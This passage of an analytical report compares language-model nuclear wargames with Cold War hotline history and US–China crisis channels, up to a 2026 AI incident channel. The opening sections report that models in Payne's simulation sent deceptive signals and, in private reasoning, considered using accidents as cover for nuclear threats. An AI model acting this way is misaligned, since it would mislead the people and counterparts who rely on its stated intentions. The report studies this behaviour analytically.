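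Accidents complicate the comparison further. When a leader chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with a more extreme one. The leader was told that this was an accident, but the rival saw only the result. In one of Payne's main examples of deception, GPT-5.2 signals 725 and then appears to carry out an all-out nuclear attack, which scores 1,000. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it had signalled, and an accident raised the action to 1,000. If the overall figures treat accidents in the same way, some of the broken promises they include were accidental.

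A real leader would most want to call the other side after an accident, to explain what happened. The rules let a model disclose an accident in a public statement, but in some of the private reasoning Payne quotes, the models consider exploiting the confusion instead. Claude considered using its rival's ignorance of an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had given it a "madman" window, because the rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

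### How rivals judged a broken signal

Each turn, the software showed the models their rival's last five signals and actions, with labels for matches and major escalations, so they did not have to remember whether the rival had kept its word. It also kept a longer record of the worst betrayals, which faded gradually. A human leader would have to notice a mismatch among conflicting reports, and advisers might disagree about whether it was one.

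Even with this help, rivals often forgave or misread mismatches between signals and actions. They rated Claude's signals highly credible 51 per cent of the time and not credible 8 per cent of the time, and they rated GPT-5.2's almost the same. Gemini's actions failed to match its signals half the time, and rivals rated its signals highly credible 21 per cent of the time and not credible equally often.

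The models also disagreed about what a mismatch between signals and actions meant. GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's habit of exceeding its signals as poor judgement or loss of control, whereas Payne sees deliberate strategy. Claude read GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on its threats as weakness. Gemini thought that GPT-5.2 might be making empty threats to hide a real attack, but still predicted restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons. Noticing a mismatch did little to help these models predict what would happen next, because bluffing, incompetence and an accident could all produce one.

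Conditional threats, such as "if you advance, we will respond", reached the rival before its next decision. Payne counted 285 of them, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent. The rates were similar for GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the threats, and Claude, which made 34, at 27 and 29 per cent. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded. Rivals usually did not de-escalate after a threat, but without the rate of de-escalation after similar turns with no threat, we cannot tell whether threats made de-escalation more likely, less likely or had no effect.

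A model could also lose because its rivals believed its signals. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Payne argues that its rivals attacked because they trusted it not to hit back. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight, partly because rivals still expected restraint. A leader who sends an honest reassurance may face the same problem if the rival is trying to learn how far it can safely go.

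The rules encouraged escalation, however. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which Payne finds remarkable. One of these was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, but a model that did so would usually have lost territory to a rival that kept fighting, and no rule made a settlement valuable to both sides.

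### Did credibility speed up the conflict?

Payne reports that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict. He suggests that when leaders believe each other's threats, they may escalate quickly and confidently rather than wait. On this view, what leaders credibly signal matters more than how credible they are. They can relax if each believes the other will hold back unless attacked, but may rush to strike first if each believes the other is about to attack.

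The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence consists of three games, each between two copies of the same model. The two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility, but their game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, the lowest nuclear step. The two copies of Gemini had low credibility and reached the nuclear level earliest, on turn 1.

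The least credible pair escalated soonest, and one of the two most credible pairs had the calmest game. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different scenarios, one about a rising power challenging a declining one and the other about keeping allies. One game per pair is too few to separate the effect of credibility from that of the model or the scenario. The Claude game shows that credibility does not guarantee restraint, but the comparison does not establish that credibility sped up the conflict.

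### Can a language model stand in for a leader?

Differences between models make it hard to apply these results to real leaders. With messages available in Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 90 per cent of games and Sonnet in none, a gap twice as large as the channel's biggest effect on any model. To predict how an American president would use a hotline, one would first have to decide which model the president resembled, and these experiments provide no basis for choosing.

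The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about strategy. In Chupilkin's game with a known end, Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction and worked through the textbook argument for attacking immediately. Payne's models wrote about escalation ladders and the reputations of declining powers. When a model behaves as a theory predicts, it may be repeating the theory, so its behavior supports the theory less than it would if the model had not been trained on it. Chupilkin says that his results are not direct evidence about states, and recommends using such experiments to explore mechanisms and generate hypotheses.

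He also warns against treating a model's private reasoning as a view into its mind. The agents wrote that text because their instructions asked for it. It can show which arguments accompanied a choice, but to find out whether an argument caused the choice, a researcher would have to change the argument and see whether the choice changed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, and he suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people. A leader who calls to say "we are not about to attack" is trying to reduce the other leader's fear, so models without that fear would be poor subjects for testing reassurance. Simulations could understate the effect of such a call, because frightened people might cling to a message that a model would not respond to, or overstate it, because people might be too frightened to trust the message.

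Payne notes that models were more aggressive than the human experts in the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues. Models could still be useful for studying a communication channel, because they might start too many wars and yet respond to messages the same way people do. To test this, researchers would have to give people and models the same game, have each group play with and without messages, and compare how much the messages changed each group's behavior. Chupilkin's game is simple enough for this, since it needs only two players, two choices and a log.

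Until someone does that, the simulations are most useful for designing exercises with human participants. For instance, Lorè and colleagues used unrelated text as a control, which suggests that a human study should include a message with no useful content, so that researchers can separate the effect of being contacted from the effect of what the rival says. Testing dozens of such variations on models first would cost far less than assembling dozens of groups of officials.

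The results apply more directly if leaders use language models to draft or interpret their messages, because the model's behaviour can then affect the crisis. Qwen responded differently to the same words when the prompt attributed them to someone else, and GPT-5.2's apparent restraint disappeared when it faced a deadline. An adviser who relied on either model to judge a message from Beijing would want to know whether its answer depended on how staff had labelled the text or how much time they had said was left.

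## How do the simulated results compare with the Cold War record?

American and Soviet leaders wrote to each other in crises where a mistake could have started a nuclear war, and historians can now read much of what they wrote. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) lists 11 known Cold War episodes in which one side used the hotline. It describes the messages of June 1967 as the only set readily open to scholars, although the US State Department has also published several from October 1973. There is less evidence from the Soviet side. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, recorded its decisions but not the details of its discussions, and Soviet officials sometimes wrote documents to justify decisions already made.

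### October 1962: slow letters and a private offer

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no hotline during the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent a long private letter suggesting that he would remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it. Before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers did not know whether Khrushchev had increased his demands or whether his colleagues had overruled him.

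On the evening of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He said the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months, as long as Moscow kept the part about Turkey secret. This back channel allowed a frank offer but was slow. Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy still sent its telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle.

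Robert Kennedy had little reason to take Dobrynin's word. In September the ambassador had assured him that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, apparently without knowing that it was already doing so. But the Americans could check the Soviet half of the October bargain themselves. Their aircraft photographed crews dismantling the launch sites, and Soviet sailors uncovered missiles on the decks of departing ships so that Americans could count them. Khrushchev had to take more on trust, since the American missiles did not leave Turkey until the following April.

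The private offer may not have changed Khrushchev's decision. Historians who have used Soviet records conclude that by the time Dobrynin's report reached the Soviet leaders' meeting on 28 October, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he would withdraw the missiles. The offer probably made his decision easier to defend. He announced the withdrawal on public radio, partly because that was the quickest way to reach Washington.

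### Why the new line carried text

In 1958, Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to American officials that the two governments set up a direct link. The United States formally proposed one in April 1962, but the talks stalled until both governments saw during the Cuban missile crisis how dangerous slow messages could be.

The State Department first considered a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that the governments chose a teletype instead because they feared that a spoken conversation would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. A leader reading a printed message could take time to reply and ask for advice. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) points out that the famous red telephone on the president's desk never existed, and that fax machines replaced the teletype in 1988.

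Simon and Simon consider the text-based hotline a poor way to negotiate, because working through a disagreement in short written messages is cumbersome. Voice or video would make that easier, but leaders could misspeak and would find it harder to deny what they had said. The original hotline was closer in form to the written messages in the language-model simulations than to the conversations between human players, who can interrupt each other and ask what an offer means.

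### June 1967: nineteen messages in six days

Johnson and Kosygin did not use the hotline in the three weeks before the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, while Egypt expelled United Nations troops and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. They exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels in late May, but Moscow did not take up Johnson's appeal for parallel action. They first used the hotline after the war had begun, too late to help prevent it.

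Kosygin sent the first message on the morning of 5 June, after the fighting had begun. Johnson answered seventy minutes later, according to the archive entry for *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). *The Liberty Incident* recounts that the two governments had until then used the line once a year to exchange New Year's greetings. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have the line extended to the White House.

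Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow sent this first message to buy time for the Arab states, because the Politburo thought they could win only if the war ran its course. The message expressed a wish for peace but offered no concrete steps, and it contained nothing that could not have waited a few hours. It mentioned fighting between Israel and Egypt but left out Jordan and Syria, which were also involved by then. Kosygin had inspected the equipment before the war and remarked that he might soon need it. Simon and Simon infer that the Politburo approved a text drafted in advance.

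The inference is reasonable, but a confused government could also have written a vague message. Simon and Simon allow that Moscow may not yet have known about the fighting in Jordan and Syria. A careful government would also prepare a message before a likely war. Johnson proposed working through the UN Security Council, and he risked little by treating Kosygin as sincere because Israel, the side he favoured, was winning. The president in the invented AI crisis would lose much more by treating a stalling counterpart as sincere.

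By the next day, the leaders could write to each other faster than their own diplomats could act. The Soviet leadership settled its ceasefire terms overnight, but Kosygin did not send them to Johnson until about ten hours later. When Johnson's answer reached Moscow, the American ambassador to the UN was already relaying its contents to his Soviet counterpart in New York. A Soviet deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. Leaders who agreed to halt work on an AI system would also depend on how quickly their officials could instruct the laboratories.

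One clear effect of Johnson's answer was that the Soviet press dropped an accusation against the United States. Egypt had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attacks, and the Soviet press had repeated the charge. American diplomats had complained through normal channels with little success. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline to check his facts, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who found no sign of American involvement. Kosygin did not have to trust Johnson, because Soviet sailors could see the carriers. But he never told Johnson what the crews had reported, so American officials spent days rebutting a claim that Moscow had quietly dropped.

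On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet or Egyptian commanders might have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention. Johnson used the hotline to explain what had happened and why the aircraft were flying. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

This message arrived quickly, Kosygin evidently believed it, and he acted on it. It is the best example in the 1967 exchange of the line being used as the two governments intended. But no one can say that it prevented a clash, because Kosygin had never personally believed that the Americans were fighting for Israel, and American diplomats also told Soviet officials about the Liberty through the embassies.

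Kosygin's threat of military action on 10 June, which led Johnson to move his fleet, came during an exchange of six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counterthreat in his replies. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not intend to occupy Damascus. Washington no longer had an embassy in Syria, so Johnson asked Kosygin to press the Syrians to stop fighting and to confirm that he had done so. Kosygin did both.

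Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mostly to the level-headed American response. Israel had also taken most of the territory it wanted by then, so the fighting might have stopped that day anyway. They add that when messages move fast, information from slower sources can arrive too late to use. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out, over lunch with an American official, how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they had lunch, his report could no longer affect the exchange.

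### October 1973: an answer that came as a nuclear alert

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. After two weeks of fighting, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated a ceasefire in Moscow. Israel kept advancing after the deadline and threatened to trap an Egyptian army of 20,000 men. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline on 23 October. His message reached Washington at 12.36 p.m. and Nixon replied at 1.10, according to the State Department's published copy, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). Nixon said he understood that Egypt had broken the ceasefire, and promised to insist that Israel respect it.

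A reply within 34 minutes was fast, but Brezhnev had good reason to doubt it. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the Pentagon's own history of these years, Kissinger had privately told the Israelis that Washington would not protest violently if their army kept advancing overnight. He expected the advance to last a few hours, but the Israelis took his words as permission to finish encircling the Egyptians. Brezhnev suspected some such arrangement. With Israeli troops still advancing, an American promise to restrain them would have sounded like stalling on Israel's behalf.

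Brezhnev wrote again the next evening, this time through his ambassador, Dobrynin, who telephoned Kissinger at 9.35 p.m. and read the letter aloud. Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Washington would not join in, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally" (Brezhnev, 1973, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*).

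The Watergate scandal was threatening to end Nixon's presidency, and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, judged him too distraught to wake. Brezhnev's letter to Nixon therefore went to a small group of unelected officials chaired by Kissinger. Kissinger wondered whether the Soviet invitation to Moscow had been a "charade" to give the Kremlin an excuse to intervene once Israel broke the ceasefire. He also thought the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness. The military evidence seemed to fit, because seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and the Soviet airlift to the region had stopped, perhaps to free the aircraft to carry troops.

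At 11.41 p.m., the group raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, their highest state of readiness since the Cuban crisis. It also ordered aircraft carriers towards the fighting. A written reply in Nixon's name reached the Soviet embassy at 5.40 a.m., six hours after the alert began. Until then, Soviet officials had to work out what the alert meant. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) wrote that he had heard about the alert on the radio. He told Moscow that the White House was trying to distract attention from Israel's conduct and from Watergate.

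The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993) is a first-hand account by a Soviet Foreign Ministry official who attended the Politburo meeting that followed the US alert. Brezhnev could not see what the alert had to do with his letter, which he thought was mainly about acting together. The defence minister wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men, and the head of the KGB thought Moscow should have answered mobilisation with mobilisation. Brezhnev suggested not responding until Nixon had cooled down, and most of the others welcomed the idea. The general staff had no plan for intervention, and Moscow was about to host a peace congress with more than 3,000 delegates.

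According to the Pentagon's history, too, the Soviet Union had no serious plan to intervene, and Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff. He meant it to push Washington into joint action, but the Americans heard mostly the threat. Nixon's explanation of 27 October, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, quoted the sentence containing the threat with one word changed. Brezhnev had written of the danger if Washington found it impossible to act "jointly" with Moscow. Nixon's version replaced "jointly", the word that mattered most to Brezhnev, with "promptly", possibly through a copying error.

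Brezhnev answered the alert by announcing that he had sent 70 observers to Egypt and was ready to work with American ones. Dobrynin (1973), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, noted that Kissinger was plainly satisfied and admitted he had hoped for this reply but had not been sure of it. Kissinger thought the alert had worked. If the Soviet evidence is right, Moscow had no planned intervention for the alert to deter, and both sides got through a dangerous night largely because Brezhnev decided to ignore what he did not understand. The New York Times' *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018), which draws on newly translated Soviet documents, similarly attributes Moscow's behaviour to "bad crisis management", whereas earlier accounts had seen a ploy to weaken American influence.

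The hotline was not always quick. The Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* records that one of Brezhnev's messages reached the White House Situation Room at 11.35 p.m. on 26 October. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that it had begun to arrive shortly after nine.

### Afghanistan in 1979 and Able Archer in 1983

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline on 28 December 1979 to demand that Brezhnev withdraw the troops he had just sent into Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied the next day that the Afghan government had asked for them. Carter said on television that this was not accurate, and he was right to doubt it, since Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them. Carter had warned of lasting damage to relations, and he followed through by restricting grain sales and asking the Senate to put off an arms treaty. Soviet troops still stayed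 for nine years. Both leaders' messages arrived, but Carter's warning, though sincere, would have had a better chance of influencing the decision to invade if he had sent it beforehand.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet military put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. Historians still argue about whether Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack or only took precautions.

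No hotline message about the exercise is publicly known. The American leaders do not seem to have realised at the time that they might need to explain it. A leader can call to calm a rival only if someone has noticed that the rival is afraid, and a frightened government may keep quiet to avoid revealing its preparations.

In September 1987, the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange routine notices, such as those about planned missile launches, through a channel separate from the hotline. An agreement requires these notices, so officials don't have to detect a crisis or decide whether it is serious enough to involve a president before sending them. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* records that, during the original hotline talks, American officials maintained that using the link outside emergencies would not make it less effective.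 Simon and Simon are less sure, and think that Kosygin's habit of treating the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many weakened its value as a sign of good will.

### Did the hotline keep the peace?

None of these crises led to a war between the superpowers, but that does not show that the hotline worked. The Cuban crisis ended peacefully before the line existed, and Able Archer passed without any known use of it. Even if the 11 known hotline episodes were independent, the absence of war would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of war as high as 24 per cent per episode.

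Leaders also choose when to use a hotline, and they may be more likely to use it when they already want a way out. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, both leaders seek a compromise in 50, and they use the hotline in 40 of those. In the other 50, at least one leader does not seek a compromise, and they use the hotline in 10. In this example, 90 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second end peacefully, whether or not the leaders use the hotline.

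| | Crises | Peaceful endings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders used the hotline | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| Leaders did not use the hotline | 50 | 29 | 58% |

The hotline did nothing, but someone who saw only these totals would conclude that it had raised the chance of peace by 24 percentage points. If leaders instead save the hotline for the worst crises, the bias runs the other way, and the hotline will seem less helpful than it is, or even harmful.

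The leaders' own testimony has a similar weakness. Two weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson told Kosygin that the hotline had helped them "alleviate the situation", a claim Simon and Simon accept only in part. In October 1973, Nixon told reporters that he had avoided a confrontation because he had "a basis of communication with Mr. Brezhnev". He was fighting to keep his job at the time and had been asleep during the decision to raise the alert.

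But the hotline can still matter when both leaders want peace, because they may need to reach each other before something goes wrong. On 27 October 1962, while Kennedy's advisers were puzzling over Khrushchev's two letters, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an accident leading to war is 1 per cent in each hour of such a crisis. A twelve-hour delay then carries a risk of about 11 per cent, and a half-hour delay about 0.5 per cent. On this argument, the line is valuable because it helps leaders who have already chosen restraint, even if it doesn't make them choose it.

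The best evidence for the hotline comes from tracing individual decisions. Moscow ignored a complaint from Johnson's diplomats but checked the position of the American carriers after he made the same complaint in his message of 6 June 1967. Kosygin passed on the news about the Liberty and pressed Syria when Johnson asked. These effects were modest, and each involved a specific fact or request. In the documents from 1967, 1973 and 1979, no hotline message persuaded a leader to abandon a major aim.

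Military officers also helped leaders by resolving false alarms without the hotline. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. Only 11 hotline episodes are known from the whole Cold War, so officers must have resolved almost all of those alarms by checking their own instruments.

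### Leaders, players and models compared

The Cold War cases resemble the simulations in some respects and differ sharply in others.

| | Cold War leaders | People in AI exercises | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Half an hour to a day for a hotline reply; nearly twelve hours for Khrushchev's letter in 1962 | Almost instant, while months of game time pass in minutes | Delivery in the same turn or the next, by rule |
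| Belief | Strongest when the recipient could check the claim | Suspicion of rivals, but also misplaced trust in a friendly player | Large differences between models, and frequent misreading of broken signals |
| Effect | Corrected facts and specific favours; a threat that led to fleet movements | One naval stand-down; late treaties that players often broke | Fewer wars in one game with messages, mostly before any agent had read one |

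Kissinger, Dobrynin and Payne's models all misread their rivals' motives. Kissinger thought Brezhnev was exploiting Watergate, which the Kremlin barely understood, and Dobrynin thought the alert was meant to distract from Watergate. Payne's models took a rival's broken signals for weakness or loss of control. The historical leaders recovered from their errors more often, however. Brezhnev ignored the alert and sent observers, whereas none of Payne's models ever chose a conciliatory action, partly because Payne's rules rewarded escalation, while Brezhnev lost little by waiting a day.

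The last-minute bargain of 1962 also fared better than those in Intelligence Rising, where teams often broke a hurried treaty as the game ended. Kennedy and Khrushchev's dealings had no fixed end, and a broken promise could have restarted the crisis. Their bargain was also much simpler than a treaty on AI, because it required Moscow to remove a known set of weapons from one island.

### Decades of contact against a few hours of play

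Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War stayed cold partly because Washington and Moscow had developed channels over decades, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and usually had hours to decide. By 1973, the two governments had dealt with each other through a long series of crises. That October, American officials took about two hours to move from Brezhnev's letter to a nuclear alert, and the Politburo then spent several hours arguing about how to answer. Players in an AI exercise may have ten minutes to decide, and many of them have never met.

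A short game may therefore underrate what experienced governments can do. Kosygin and Johnson already had ambassadors, translators and a UN forum to help turn a message into a ceasefire. In most AI exercises, the players have to invent such arrangements during the crisis. But experience gave the superpowers little insight into each other's motives in 1973, even though Kissinger had been in Moscow only days earlier. Years of contact seem to have helped more with reaching and carrying out an agreement.

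### Visible missiles against hidden software

Many of the messages that Cold War leaders trusted concerned things they could observe for themselves. American aircraft photographed the missiles leaving Cuba, and Soviet ships tracked the American carriers. An AI laboratory that promises to stop training a system has no such visible evidence to offer. On this point, the suspicion in the AI exercises may be a better guide to a future crisis than Kosygin's willingness to accept Johnson's word about aircraft his navy could watch.

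Seeing a weapon does not reveal what its owner intends, though. In 1973, the Americans correctly observed that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that transport aircraft had stopped flying, but they drew the wrong conclusion. In an AI race, the president might be unsure both whether the Chinese system was still running and what Beijing meant to do with it, and a message would have to settle both doubts.

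### A stable balance against a race

By 1967, each superpower could expect to suffer terrible damage in a nuclear war whoever struck first, and a day's delay would not change that, so leaders could wait for a reply. In the invented AI crisis, every week brings China nearer to a lead that the United States may never close, so the United States loses ground by waiting. The runner-up in Intelligence Rising has the same motive to attack. The Cold War cases provide little evidence about whether a call can restrain a leader in that position, because neither superpower thought it would lose the whole contest within weeks.

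The closest Cold War parallel is the Israeli advance of October 1973. Each hour of fighting tightened Israel's encirclement of the Egyptian army, so an American promise to restrain Israel meant little to Moscow unless the troops stopped. Washington only partly controlled its advancing ally, much as the American team in the online game only partly controlled Alphabet. Kempkey and colleagues argue that loose ties between great powers and the forces they backed helped keep local wars from spreading, because a patron could hold back while its client fought. An American president could not keep the same distance from an American laboratory whose work threatened to decide the race. Beijing would probably hold the president responsible for that work, as Moscow held Nixon responsible for Israel.

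## Do US–China crisis lines work, and what does the 2026 AI incident channel add?

Most AI exercises pit Washington against Beijing, which have a worse record of crisis calls than Washington and Moscow. The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the two defence ministries since 2008. In several of the worst crises since then, American officials called and nobody with authority in Beijing would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

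### Calls that Beijing did not take

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to phone Chinese President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for a week. The US government said the CIA had picked the wrong building because of bad maps, but China rejected that explanation.

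On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held them. American diplomats spent much of the first day looking for someone in Beijing who would speak to them. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, then negotiated the wording of a letter with the foreign ministry. In the final version, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, and China released the crew after 11 days.

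The Defence Telephone Link opened in April 2008. Senior defence officials use it for calls that their staffs arrange beforehand, so it suits planned conversations better than emergencies. It also connects officials with unequal powers. China's defence minister is mainly a diplomat, who can pass on a message from the American defence secretary but can't order a ship to turn round. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the forces.

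China suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They included regular meetings on safety at sea, which resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, but Beijing refused. Five days later, the Chinese defence ministry said the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

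American governments have also withheld contact. The day before the shootdown, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing in protest at the balloon. But he announced the decision publicly and conveyed it through diplomats who were still talking to each other, whereas the unanswered calls left American officials guessing.

### Two explanations for the silence

One explanation is that the Chinese system is too centralised to answer quickly. Anything an officer or diplomat says on the telephone may commit the government to an account of events that the top leadership has not approved, so it is safer not to answer until instructions arrive. The first day of the 2001 crisis fits this explanation well, since local commanders may not have told Beijing the whole truth about the collision and the leadership needed time to decide what it wanted.

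The other explanation is that Beijing objects to crisis lines on principle. Chinese officials and scholars argue that American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating so close to China, and that a hotline makes these operations safer to conduct. They often compare it to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. In June 2023, Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory.

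The argument is sound, though limited. If American forces came close to Chinese forces 1,000 times a year, one encounter in 1,000 caused an accident, and one accident in ten led to fighting, the two countries would fight about once every ten years. A hotline that resolved half of the accidents that would otherwise lead to fighting would reduce this to once every twenty years. But if Washington felt safer and doubled its patrols, the risk would return to its old level, and China would face twice as many patrols.

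There is no public evidence that a hotline has ever led Washington to send more patrols. The argument that hotlines encourage patrols also suits Beijing, because American commanders worry more about each patrol when they are unsure whether anyone will answer.

If centralisation were the only problem, Chinese officials would start answering once the leadership had made up its mind. In February 2023 it clearly had, because the ministry publicly gave its reasons for not answering. The 2022 suspension was also deliberate, and seems to have been meant to punish Washington over Taiwan. Better equipment or more duty officers might have shortened the silence in 2001, but would not have shortened the other two.

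### Times when contact helped

In October 2020, American intelligence reports suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Milley later told Congress that he had been trying to calm the Chinese. American officials noticed the fear in time to address it, which they had not done during Able Archer in 1983.

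Nearly everything known about those calls comes from the American side, and no one can say whether China would have acted on its fears. But Li did take the calls, which offered him reassurance without hurting him politically. A call after the Belgrade embassy bombing or the balloon shootdown would have required a Chinese leader to hear out a government that had just humiliated his country. An AI accident could put Chinese leaders in a similar position.

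Routine military contact has held up better recently. The two navies met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 under a 1998 maritime safety agreement, and a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China went ahead with the Shanghai talks even though Washington had announced new limits on its access to AI chips two days before they began. But the working group has met only four times since it began in October 2020, so the people who would handle a military crisis have met in this format only about once every two years.

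### From Geneva to the White House

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese about American restrictions on it. No second round followed under President Biden, although he and Xi agreed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

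Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former American officials' argument that the talks would teach Washington about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this would have a good reason to say as little as possible at the talks.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, with chip export controls left off the agenda, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two presidents agreed to the channel in Washington five days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel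 therefore rests on what each government says its president accepted.

The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", whereas the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, as EconoTimes reported. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), and China planned it for November. These differences are harmless by themselves, but if officials cannot agree on a name for the technology, they may also disagree about which systems the channel covers.

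On 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that the new arrangement looked more American than Chinese. The reporter said China had argued for broad international rules on AI, while Washington preferred something limited to safety and early warning (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). In his reply, as published by Xinhua, Guo stressed the central role of the United Nations and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue and other routes (*米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). He did not mention the incident channel, although the reporter had asked about it.

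### What the two governments had settled by early December

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes, he also said that each government would be able to alert the other quickly and directly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. China's public summary did not list pre-release testing among the subjects for discussion.

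Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better communication to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The details of the incident channel were still to come, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Within a day of a friendly meeting, the two governments were describing its results differently. Bessent said in a television interview the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the channel. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's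 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

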